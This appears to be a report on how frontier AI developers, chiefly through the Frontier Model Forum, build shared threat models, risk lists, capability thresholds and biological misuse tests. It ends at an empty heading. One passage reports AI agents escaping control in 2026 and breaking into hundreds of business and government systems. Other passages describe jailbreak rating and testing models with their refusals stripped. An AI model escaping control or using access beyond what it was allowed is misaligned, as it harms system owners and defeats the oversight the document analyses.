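# Shared threat models for frontier AI misuse

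## What a shared threat model is and who builds one

A threat model is a structured account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and where a particular technology would help them. The practice comes from cybersecurity and national security. In AI safety, the technology is a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and the harms are on the scale of mass casualties or the loss of services a whole country depends on. Developers use threat models to decide what to test before a release, which requests a model should refuse, and when a new model needs stronger protection than the last one.

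Each large developer has its own threat model. Since 2023 the leading American companies have also worked on shared ones, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they fund and oversee. Biologists, security researchers and other specialists have helped with this work. Groups in Europe and China have drawn up their own lists.

### From a broad fear to something testable

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon or a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work back to the help a model could give. They can also start with something a model can do and ask who would misuse it. The Forum recommends doing both. Analysts then narrow the list of scenarios using forecasts, expert surveys, workshops, the history of comparable technologies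 and tabletop exercises, in which participants play through an imagined crisis.

The process produces a set of threat scenarios, which are concrete cases within a threat model, each with a specified kind of actor, target, method and outcome. "AI could help terrorists" is too vague to be a scenario, because nobody could design a test for it. Two of the Forum's examples come much closer: people of low or moderate skill who use a model to develop a known chemical weapon, and highly skilled people who use one to develop a new biological weapon. The first group would need basic instruction and help correcting mistakes, while the second would need help at the edge of current research. A model might be useful to only one of these groups, so a single test of "weapons knowledge" would not show which one it could help. A full scenario also sets out the tasks involved, the model abilities that matter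 for each, and the other tools the actor would use.

A risk taxonomy covers more risks than a threat model does, but in less detail. It is an ordered list of the kinds of risk that a developer or group agrees to assess. The Forum's members draw theirs from three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act on their own against human intentions.

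Testers try to measure uplift to find out whether a model makes a scenario more likely. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the other resources available. In the simplest design, one group attempts a task with ordinary internet access, another attempts it with the internet and the model, and the uplift is the difference between their results. Most harmful plans have a bottleneck, a step that usually stops people. A modest uplift at the bottleneck adds more danger than a large uplift on a step that anyone could already manage. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, made a similar argument about cyber tests in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee. He said that measuring abstract abilities is useful, but that evaluations should follow realistic threat models and the tasks that real attackers carry out.

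Developers then need thresholds to decide how to act on the results. A capability threshold is a predefined ability that triggers closer assessment or stronger protection once a model has it. Some thresholds are instead defined by a harmful outcome that the model would make possible. In the Forum's sequence, a model crosses an "enabling capability threshold" when releasing it without additional safeguards could enable extreme harm. The developer adds safeguards and then applies a further threshold for acceptable training or deployment. If the model still doesn't meet that threshold, the developer restricts its release or stops training it.

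A shared document can therefore specify which harms count, how they would come about, and what evidence would show that a model makes them more likely. Companies have found the harms easiest to agree on. In 2025 the Forum reported an emerging consensus on the three domains, but its members still differed in how they expected the risks to appear, how they judged likelihood and what they did in response. Evidence is harder to agree on partly because a shared standard could oblige a company to delay a product, whereas a company loses nothing by agreeing that biological weapons are bad. The evidence is also thin. Nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from the historical failure rates of components, but AI developers have no comparable record, so most of their estimates are qualitative and the few numerical ones often come from expert judgement.

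### Why rivals would share one, and why they might refuse

Two developers can each say that a new model stayed below their threshold for biological risk and mean quite different things by it. When the Frontier Model Forum began its series of technical reports in April 2025, it said a main reason for harmonising methods was to let outsiders compare one company's assurances with another's.

Another reason to share a threat model is that few people understand how biological attacks fail, and an AI company has no obvious need for a large staff of virologists. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* seeks out specialists in virology, microbiology, bioengineering and pandemic preparedness on behalf of all the members, which is presumably more efficient than having six companies ask the same people the same questions.

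Competition is the motive that bears most on safety. If a developer holds every model to a fixed standard of risk while its rivals release similar models with weaker safeguards, it loses business, and the public gains little because the dangerous help is available elsewhere. The Forum acknowledges that a fixed standard could handicap a developer in this way. The alternative is to judge marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. But then each release raises the baseline for the next one, and small increases can add up to a large one, which the Forum calls "risk creep". A common standard would ease both problems if every serious competitor kept to it. The Forum's membership is too narrow to guarantee that. Of the 12 developers that had published risk policies by April 2025, six were not members, including xAI and NVIDIA.

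There are also good reasons to limit sharing. A useful threat model identifies the steps at which attackers usually fail, so a detailed one helps attackers too. The Forum calls this an information hazard and adds an "attention hazard", the risk that publicity will draw interest to a dangerous idea. Companies also have commercial secrets to protect, including the weak points of their own safeguards.

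Lawyers are likely to be wary too. Once a company has endorsed a statement that a certain ability is dangerous, a court or regulator could judge its next release against that statement. Competition law is a more immediate worry because it restricts agreements between rivals. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may exchange under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain material they had volunteered to the government. A blanket exemption is unlikely. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in September 2026 for a narrow antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies that were also lobbying for new rules. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) attributes his suspicion to a concern that coordination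 could protect the few firms already at the frontier from newcomers.

Some companies do not want anyone else to judge their models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). Meta holds that each company should take responsibility for its own products, yet it belongs to the Forum. Its membership is compatible with that view as long as the Forum's members describe threats together and each decides alone how to respond.

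### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications*, and Meserole named the same six members in June 2026. To qualify, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, that it has safety reviews that can delay a release, and that it supports outside research. The Forum's *Membership* also requires it to commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. A model counts as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer can trail the leaders by some distance and still be eligible.

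Member fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, according to its *Our mission*. The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for business associations, but says it does no lobbying. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025, which is small for this industry. It also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research programme that the Forum's four founders set up with charitable donors. The fund had awarded more than $9 million in grants by the end of 2025.

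Representatives of the member companies make up the Frontier Model Forum's board. At the end of 2025, at least four of the six held posts in policy or public affairs. In the Forum's founding period, its *Our purpose* announced an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The Forum's current description of its governance mentions an executive director and the members' board, but no advisory board. The companies therefore both fund and oversee the discussion of their own models. The Forum's documents are best read as what six competitors were willing to endorse, though this doesn't make them wrong.

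The Frontier Model Forum divides its work into five workstreams: biology, cyber, nuclear, security (protecting the models themselves from theft and tampering) and frameworks. The nuclear workstream is the newest; it was not in the December 2025 annual report, which listed the other four, but had appeared in the menu of the Forum's *Updates* by June 2026. Members also share information about threats through a private channel, under an agreement from March 2025.

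The frameworks workstream covers the policies through which a company puts a threat model into effect. A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy on which extreme risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. Most large developers now have one because of the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where 16 companies promised to develop and publish such policies by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Frontier Model Forum counted twelve developers that had done so by April 2025, and every Forum member's framework now treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

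### How a Forum document comes about

A document usually comes out of a workstream's meetings. For biology, the Forum held bi-monthly working groups of member-company staff and outside biosafety experts. According to the annual report, these meetings informed three briefs: one on types of safety test, one on how much of the results to disclose, and one on the threshold at which a model needs more scrutiny. Workshops and consultations with other specialists supply knowledge that the companies lack. Before a document on biology is published, experts in the field review it for information that could help an attacker.

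The Forum then publishes the result, often under a title that marks it as provisional. Of the 18 issue briefs on its publications list, five have "preliminary" in their titles and three more have "early" or "emerging". These labels fit the state of the evidence. They also make it easier for a company to endorse a taxonomy, since it can still abandon it later.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents Version 1.0 of a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are reproducible techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The Forum invited outside comments on the published version until 21 December 2026 and said it would review them "in consultation with our members" before issuing an update. In the meantime, it will test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. This is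 the right thing to check, because companies would not share a scale in practice if each interpreted it differently.

Much of this work is not public. The Forum's publications list goes back to its first day and contains briefs, reports, testimony and news, but no minutes, drafts or statements of dissent. An outsider cannot tell whether six companies agreed on a threshold at once or whether one held out until the others weakened it. The announcement of the jailbreak scale includes supporting quotations from five members but none from Meta, and the Forum did not explain Meta's absence there. The Forum's brief on disclosure sorts test results into those the public may see, those only trusted experts may see, and those a company should keep to itself, so some will stay private by design. A reader's best check is to compare the shared text with each company's own framework and see how much of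 it appears there.

Three of the Forum's four founders now want a body with a wider remit. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organisation (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). People familiar with the plan told The Information that the companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Li Jia (2026), in a Chinese-language article for Wallstreetcn, writes that it is meant to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and set criteria for whether a company has kept its voluntary promises. The Forum has published descriptions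 and advice on several of these subjects, but it does not certify compliance.

The planners had not decided who would be members. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face the first round of assessments. Some in the industry feared that the new body would exclude these developers from writing the standards. A participant in the Forum's work doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new ones mainly to respond to public concern.

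## The Forum's common list of extreme risks

In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published a report on how its six members decide which risks count as extreme and when a model has come too close to posing one. The report mostly describes what the members' existing policies have in common, so the common list is not a binding agreement.

The list leaves out most of what can go wrong with an AI model. Developers have ordinary policies for problems such as biased answers and bad medical advice, and those policies can work tolerably well when a company has time to notice a harm and fix it. The Forum reserves frontier AI frameworks for harms that it would be too late to fix after they were noticed.

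### Four tests for an extreme risk

According to the Forum, frameworks are most useful for risks with four features. The model must add danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines provide, which the Forum calls heightened marginal risk. The harm must be severe and large in scale, meaning serious harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. It must have a credible pathway, even if it is unlikely. And it must happen so fast, or be so hard to reverse, that a developer could not count on having time to react.

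The Forum acknowledges that developers share no numerical definition of "large". It cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. Some AI laws use a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, adopted that threshold for his own work and explained why in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would meet the laws' threshold but fall short of the Register's.

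A biological attack by people with little training passes all four tests. A model that could coach them through laboratory work would give them something a search engine does not. The attack could kill far more than 1,000 people, specialists can describe a plausible route, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading. The claim about coaching most needs evidence, and it may be true of only some models, so putting biology on the list commits a developer only to checking whether its own model can provide that coaching.

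In April 2025, OpenAI removed political persuasion from its framework because it did not fit the company's criteria for inclusion, which resemble the Forum's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying with its models through its terms of service, and monitor for violations. The exclusion is easiest to defend on speed, because swaying an electorate usually takes weeks, which gives opponents, journalists and platforms time to respond. It is harder to defend on reversibility, because elections are not rerun on the grounds that the winner's advertising was too persuasive. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasoning unpersuasive, and Google still tracks harmful manipulation. The criteria therefore leave room for judgement, and much depends on how an analyst describes the harm.

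OpenAI also requires a risk to be measurable, which the Forum does not. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led comparison of company frameworks with international risk-management standards, lists measurability among OpenAI's criteria. The rule is practical because a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. But a developer that follows it strictly could drop a serious risk because no one has built a test for it yet.

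### From a scenario to a test

Once a risk is on the list, analysts need scenarios. They can work backward from a catastrophe, such as an outbreak, by asking what the attackers would have needed, but this finds only catastrophes that people have already imagined. They can also work forward from a model's new ability, such as interpreting images of laboratory work. This may reveal a danger that no existing scenario includes, but it may also lead to speculation. The Forum recommends combining the two methods, and these weaknesses are a good reason to do so. Forecasts of when a model might acquire an ability then help to narrow the results, as do specialists who know where real plans fail.

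The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published in April 2025, explains how a scenario becomes a test. For example, if experts believe that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill usually stops novices from carrying out a biological attack, that skill is the bottleneck. Testers then design an evaluation to find out whether the model could get a novice through laboratory procedures. They compare the result with a threshold the developer wrote down in advance, such as the model being able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a weapon.

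Developers usually begin with a relative capability assessment, which takes less work. They run the new model on standard benchmarks and compare its scores with those of a model they have already judged. If it scores consistently lower on biology than a model that was safe without safeguards, they can stop there. If it is about as capable as a model that was safe only because of its safeguards, they can reuse those safeguards. The method is weakest for the most capable models. Near a threshold, a small gain on a benchmark could correspond to a large gain in dangerous ability, and when a model outperforms all its predecessors, developers have no safe model at or above its level to compare it with.

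Testers use the bottleneck assessment for models that a simple comparison cannot clear. They may use expert-written questions, attempts by specialists to misuse the model, or trials in which some participants have the model and others do not. They usually compare the results with the performance of human experts. If a novice with the model still performs well below a specialist with a doctorate, testers take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. They also try to find the most the model can do. Safety training can hide an ability that a determined user might still reach, so many testers use a version with most of its refusals removed. They may also add a safety margin, because users often find better ways to draw out a model's abilities in the months after release.

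If the model gets past every bottleneck that experts can identify, the developer may add safeguards as a precaution or move to a threat simulation. In a simulation, testers measure how much the model helps novices with a harmless imitation of a long part of the scenario. A simulation is slower and more expensive, but it doesn't require guessing in advance which step matters most.

That guess is the weak point of the bottleneck method. The Forum gives the example of experts who treat thinking up new biological threats as the bottleneck. A model could do badly at that and still help an attacker in a way nobody tested. Attackers could also combine two models, one good at ideas and one good at carrying them out, even if neither had seemed dangerous when assessed alone. Sharing a threat model spreads expert knowledge to companies that lack it, but it also spreads the experts' mistakes. If six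 developers adopt the same wrong bottleneck, their reassuring results will look like independent confirmation.

The second full International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

### The three domains

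The Forum found that every member's framework included at least two of three domains. The members' main concern about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is the spread of abilities that only a few well-resourced groups used to have. Their main concern about advanced cyberattacks is that attackers could disrupt several essential services at once, either with new methods that get past current defences or with far less expertise than such attacks once required.

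The third domain, advanced autonomous behaviour, fits awkwardly beside the other two because it may involve no attacker. The Forum has in mind AI systems that might pursue unintended aims that emerged in training, or might automate AI research so quickly that other dangers arrive before anyone has prepared for them. A threat model for misuse is built around a person and the obstacles that stop them, and in these cases there may also be no history of failed attempts from which to infer a bottleneck.

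In June 2025 the Forum described these risks as entirely novel, without the precedents that exist for weapons and cyberattacks, but that description soon became outdated. According to the Harvard Gazette, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google escaped control in 2026 and broke into hundreds of American and Australian business and government systems. The breaches fell well short of mass harm, but it is now much easier to argue that a credible pathway exists than it was when the Forum drew up its list.

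### Four kinds of threshold

A developer also has to choose what to measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares four possibilities.

A compute threshold is a set amount of computing used to train a model. The Forum thinks it is at best a first filter for choosing which models to test. Training compute is easy to measure, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But better algorithms can make a small model dangerous, and many large models are harmless, so testing them would waste time.

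A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated probability and size of a harm. It comes closest to what the public cares about, and other industries use it. In aviation, the accepted rate of catastrophic failure is less than one per billion flight hours, which Ziosi and colleagues convert to about one in 114,155 years of aircraft operation. AI developers lack the failure records that such a figure is based on. Engineering also can't settle how many expected deaths are acceptable, so someone would have to decide.

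Capability thresholds are the usual compromise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI research organisation METR, compared 12 company policies and found capability thresholds in nine. Testers can measure an ability more easily than a probability, and an ability is more closely connected to harm than the size of a training run is. But the danger also depends on who can use the model and how. The same knowledge of biology is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that a few hospitals use under supervision.

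Meta has favoured an outcome threshold. It starts with a result it considers intolerable, describes scenarios that could produce that result, and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" any of them. This avoids treating biological expertise as a danger in itself, when the same expertise could help to develop drugs. The Forum considers the approach promising. However, if two companies release models that can each enable the same attack, neither model uniquely enables it, even though the attack is still just as possible.

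The Forum describes the usual sequence of thresholds, first for a dangerous ability and then for acceptable training or deployment, as an "if-then" structure. The ability might be what Meta calls "PhD level proficiency in biology". Once a model reaches it, the developer weighs the model's abilities against the strength of its safeguards and society's capacity to withstand an attack, because the ability alone does not prove that the model would cause harm. This second judgement also depends on the form of release, and Meta considers closed deployment, limited release and open weights separately. The structure lets developers avoid paying for heavy protection years before they need it, while having a plan ready for when they do.

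In OpenAI's version, the company must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" threshold. For a model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, it needs them during development, even if it never intends to release the model.

The structure had its first serious use in 2025. *International AI Safety Report*, an update on technical safeguards and risk management (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. Acting without proof that a model has crossed a threshold is the more cautious approach, and probably the only workable one when the tests are so imprecise.

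### Dangerous compared with what?

Each of these judgements needs a baseline, which can be the world at a fixed date, such as 2023, or whatever is available now, including rivals' latest models. A fixed baseline can put a careful developer at a disadvantage, and it doesn't account for changes unrelated to AI. A moving baseline measures only marginal risk, so it allows risk creep, in which small increases add up over time.

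A hypothetical example shows how quickly risk creep can build up. Suppose that developers must add safeguards whenever a new model raises the risk of a catastrophe by 10% or more over the model before it. Ten models are released in turn, and each raises the risk by 5%, so none meets the trigger. After ten releases, the risk is about 63% higher than it was at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). If the developers had compared every model with the original situation, the second release would have met the trigger, because the total rise by then was 10.25%.

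The releases need not come from one company. If six developers each release two models a year and compare them with their rivals' latest, ten releases take about ten months. Real assessments are also much too crude to detect a 5% change, so a developer could sincerely report no increase ten times in a row.

The table shows the Forum members' positions in 2025. Most of it comes from the Frontier Model Forum's June report, and OpenAI's fixed date comes from METR.

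| Member | What it compared a model with | Whether it could do less if rivals did less |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The situation in 2023, for its first assessment of a model | Yes, if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would stay more cautious than the rival and call for regulation |
| OpenAI | For biology and chemistry, the tools available in 2021 | Yes, if a rival had released a similar system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that overall risk did not meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective |
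| Google | For security levels, other widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe harm | Yes. Its use of its own protocols could depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
| Microsoft | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | The baseline already allows for it |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models | The baseline already allows for it |
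| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | The baseline already allows for it |

The split between fixed and marginal baselines is not entirely clean. Anthropic and OpenAI used a fixed date to decide whether a model was dangerous, but left themselves some freedom in how to respond if a competitor behaved worse. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon needed no such exception because their baseline moves when a rival releases a dangerous model, and they have no policy change to announce. On this point, the OpenAI clause, which drew criticism for letting competitors set the standard, is more transparent.

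Some positions have since changed. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a third version of Google's framework that September, under which Google measures the extra harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats against a baseline without generative AI. That baseline does not change as other companies' models improve. Anthropic's 2026 policy provides for reports on absolute as well as marginal risk and separates the company's own plans from what it wants the whole industry to do, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. OpenAI said in May 2026 that its 2025 framework was still the foundation of its approach, but by August it was rewriting the framework, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. METR's December 2025 comparison listed Microsoft, Meta and Amazon with the same frameworks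 that the Forum had described.

The Forum has not settled the matter. In 2025 it suggested that developers could promise to keep their standards at least as strict as the industry's current level, and share enough about their safeguards for others to check that they had. This would discourage developers from competing by lowering their standards, but it would also lock in the industry's current level, whatever that was. The Forum's newer scale for rating jailbreaks uses a moving baseline, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* points out, so the same jailbreak could get a lower rating in 2028 than in 2026.

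### How far the companies agree

Independent comparisons partly support the Forum's claim of an emerging consensus. Bengio and colleagues found that company frameworks focus mainly on the Forum's three domains. Of the 12 policies on METR's list, 11 mention biological threats in some form and most cover cyberattacks.

There is less agreement on autonomy, loss of control and automated AI research. Only eight of the 12 cover any of these, and the four that don't include Meta, a Forum member. The members that do cover this domain differ in scope. Google includes misalignment as well as automated research, while OpenAI and Amazon list only automated research. The label "CBRN" is also too broad for OpenAI's and Meta's lists, which name chemical and biological risks but not radiological or nuclear ones.

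The policies' levels are also hard to compare. Microsoft rates a model "Critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI rates help for novices with known biological and chemical threats as "High", and reserves "Critical" for dangerous new agents or production without human involvement. Readers could therefore easily mistake a "High" rating from one company for the equivalent of a "High" rating from the other.

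Ziosi and colleagues compare the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with standards such as ISO 31000, a general guide to managing risk used in many industries. Standards of this kind give an organisation a procedure for finding risks rather than a list of them. The procedure covers where harm could come from, whom it could affect and how reliable the available information is. The companies' frameworks mostly start with a list. Several companies mention threat modelling, but they rarely publish the resulting threat models, so outsiders cannot check why biology was included or why something else was left out.

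The Oxford-led group also found that companies seldom justify their thresholds or connect them to the likelihood and severity of harm. Anthropic did better than most by explaining that it had modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. But nobody can say whether a given level represents as much danger for biological risk as it does for automated research. Bengio and colleagues similarly found no clear method for defining acceptable risk, and observed that a company's threshold is often visible only in how the company responds.

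This is a serious gap, though it is partly due to the subject. ISO 31000 assumes an organisation that can say what its product is for, which the maker of a general-purpose model can't do. Ziosi and colleagues also credit the frameworks with features that the general standards rarely have, such as early warning signs that trigger deeper testing, and they favour combining the two. The Forum's report partly does this by giving reasons for including a risk and describing a search for new ones. But its four tests describe what the members' choices have in common, and it is hard to know whether the members used the tests to choose the risks or derived them from the list afterwards.

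### Who chooses the list

The obvious objection is that the companies themselves decide what counts as a reason for them to slow down. This can distort the list even if they act in good faith, because a company will find it easier to recognise a danger that comes from terrorists than one that comes from its own business.

A survey of 272 experts from 37 countries gives the objection some support. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked the experts about 24 categories of risk, and GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the five they expected to cause the most severe harms. Two of the five, dangerous AI capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, fit the Forum's list well. The list omits the other three, which are competitive dynamics, the centralisation of power and sophisticated false information.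 The first two of these are largely about the conduct of AI companies and governments.

The Forum's tests would unintentionally exclude much of this. Power usually concentrates over years, and competition erodes caution gradually. Both tend to fail the speed test because neither looks like an event that strikes before a developer can react. That result is defensible, since a threshold on a single model is a poor tool against a slow change in the whole economy. Still, somebody has to deal with the risks that the frameworks leave out. The risk scholar Andrew Maynard calls them "orphan risks" in Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, though he also says the companies have been surprisingly diligent in mapping the dangers of their technology.

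The Forum answers that companies should not have the last word on how much risk is acceptable. It says developers can be open about their thresholds and reasons, but the trade-off between risk and benefit "requires inclusive public discourse" and institutions that represent the public's priorities. This position is reasonable but doesn't fully answer the objection, because it addresses how much of a listed risk society should tolerate, while the objection is about which risks get listed. The Forum also proposes no procedure for the public to overrule a member in the meantime.

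A better defence is that governments have independently picked much the same risks. Casper says that the AI institutes of the United States and Britain, like the companies, mainly worry about biological, chemical and cyber risks. Officials have decades of experience with these dangers, so it would be odd if the companies had ignored them.

Where the law specifies a list of risks, however, that list differs from the industry's. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The last closely resembles the persuasion category that OpenAI had removed from its own framework 13 months earlier.

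## The biological misuse threat model

Between December 2024 and July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published five documents on how AI models could help someone cause a biological catastrophe. None is a complete threat model, but together they cover who might misuse a model, where it could help them, and how developers can test for that help and block it. The first document classifies the tests, and only the last sets out the pathways of harm in full.

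### How the Forum built the model

The Frontier Model Forum first published a taxonomy of biological safety tests in December 2024. Developers' tests of their models' biological abilities differed widely in purpose and method, and the taxonomy gave developers shared terms for describing them. It also divided the creation of a biological threat into broad steps, so that testers could match each test to a step. In March 2025 the Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* added advice on how much of the results to publish.

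Two months later, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) described the one biological threshold that all six Forum members shared in some form. In July, the Forum published *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), which covered protective measures. The fifth document, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), followed a year later and examined what happens when an AI agent operates specialised biological software.

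Outside experts contributed to all five, but the Forum identifies them by field and not by name, so readers cannot tell whether anyone who has investigated a real biological attack took part. The Forum consulted researchers in AI and biology for the 2024 taxonomy. People from universities, industry and government joined the discussions on thresholds, and biosafety and biosecurity specialists advised on the mitigations. Readers can judge the sources cited in the footnotes, which include the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

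### Novices and experts

The Forum describes two pathways from a capable model to a biological catastrophe. In the first, a model lowers the barriers to entry by explaining, correcting and planning, so that people with little training can do work that used to require a specialist. The model doesn't have to advance biology to do this. In the second, a model raises the ceiling of harm by helping skilled people develop something worse than they could have without it.

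In 2025 the members fully agreed only on the importance of the novice pathway. A model reaches their common threshold if it could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. Crossing the threshold does not prove that an attack has become feasible, since attackers would still need a laboratory and materials.

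The companies' own definitions differ in detail. Google's threshold concerned a "low-resourced actor", while Anthropic's assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to spend. Amazon asked whether a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, which is stricter than asking whether they could do it once. All the companies required the help to be "significant", "meaningful" or something similar, but the Forum acknowledged that these words have no agreed meaning.

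Four of the six frameworks also had thresholds for experts. Microsoft's, for example, covered people with doctorates who use a model to develop a new threat. The Forum had in mind trained individuals in small groups or in state programmes with moderate resources.

The two pathways need different tests. Testers can study the novice pathway by watching novices use a model. The novice's performance matters more than the model's, because a model that can give the right answer may still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask or can't recognise a mistake.

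Testers learn much less about experts from trials of this kind, so a model that passes every novice trial could still be dangerous in the hands of a professional. Few people are qualified to take part in an expert trial, and they already know most of what they could learn from a model. The worrying outcome would also be something new, so testers have no established result to score against, and they cannot ask anyone to make it. The Forum instead recommends that biosafety experts probe a model's ability to generate and judge ideas. It also suggests checking whether a model can predict the results of unpublished experiments, which would suggest expert-level reasoning.

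### Classifying the tests

The 2024 taxonomy sorts tests by method and by domain. It has three main methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored automatically, so testers can easily repeat it and compare models. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and adapt to the model's answers, which makes red-teaming better for finding dangers that nobody had listed. A controlled trial measures uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

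The domain is the kind of ability the test covers. The taxonomy has four domains, and a good result in any of them leaves an important question unanswered.

| Domain | What testers ask | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | Does the model know general biological facts and concepts? | Whether it adds anything to a textbook |
| Scientific reasoning | Can it do research tasks with several steps, such as reviewing literature or interpreting figures? | Whether the skill carries over to dangerous work |
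| Hazardous biological knowledge | Can it supply the specific knowledge that a step towards a biological threat requires? | Whether a user could act on the answer |
| Automated processes | Can it carry out a step itself? | Whether it could connect that step to the others |

The Forum lists six steps for hazardous knowledge: ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification (increasing an attack's effect on society). Testers can then specify exactly what they have measured, such as "a benchmark of hazardous knowledge at the design step", and see which combinations nobody has tried.

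Some tests in these domains are also safeguard evaluations, which measure how much dangerous help users can still get from a model after its developer has added protections. Testers run most of the other tests before the developer adds them.

Benchmarks dominated the field at the time. Of the 18 public sources in the Forum's appendix, 12 used benchmarks and only six used a controlled trial. This preference is understandable, since a benchmark can take hours rather than the months a laboratory trial can take. But the novice threshold concerns what people can do, and benchmarks have no human participants. In its 2025 brief on thresholds, the Forum advised developers to rely on several kinds of evidence together, and acknowledged that nobody yet knew which combination would be enough.

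### What outsiders may see

Under the March 2025 brief, the public may see a test's research question, general method, main findings and limitations. Trusted contacts, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, may also see detailed methods and fully specified threat models. Only those responsible for dealing with the risk may see training data, private datasets and a model's specific weaknesses.

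The Forum would therefore not publish a complete biological threat model even if it had one. For the most severe threats, it advises keeping the full version mostly private even among trusted contacts. This caution is sensible, but it leaves the public to accept a company's reassurance without seeing the scenario it tested. Some of the experts the Forum consulted wanted more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since there is less to hide. Many also wanted developers to disclose publicly how they had enhanced a model for testing, but according to a footnote, there was too little agreement to recommend it.

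*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, shows that a company could reveal more without giving attackers useful information. Its sample text describes a small group of attackers with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, for whom specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier. It then connects each test to that description, so a reader could check whether the test fits the threat.

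Real reports have been less consistent. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used the STREAM standard to assess three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each contained useful details that the other two left out.

### A laboratory trial with novices

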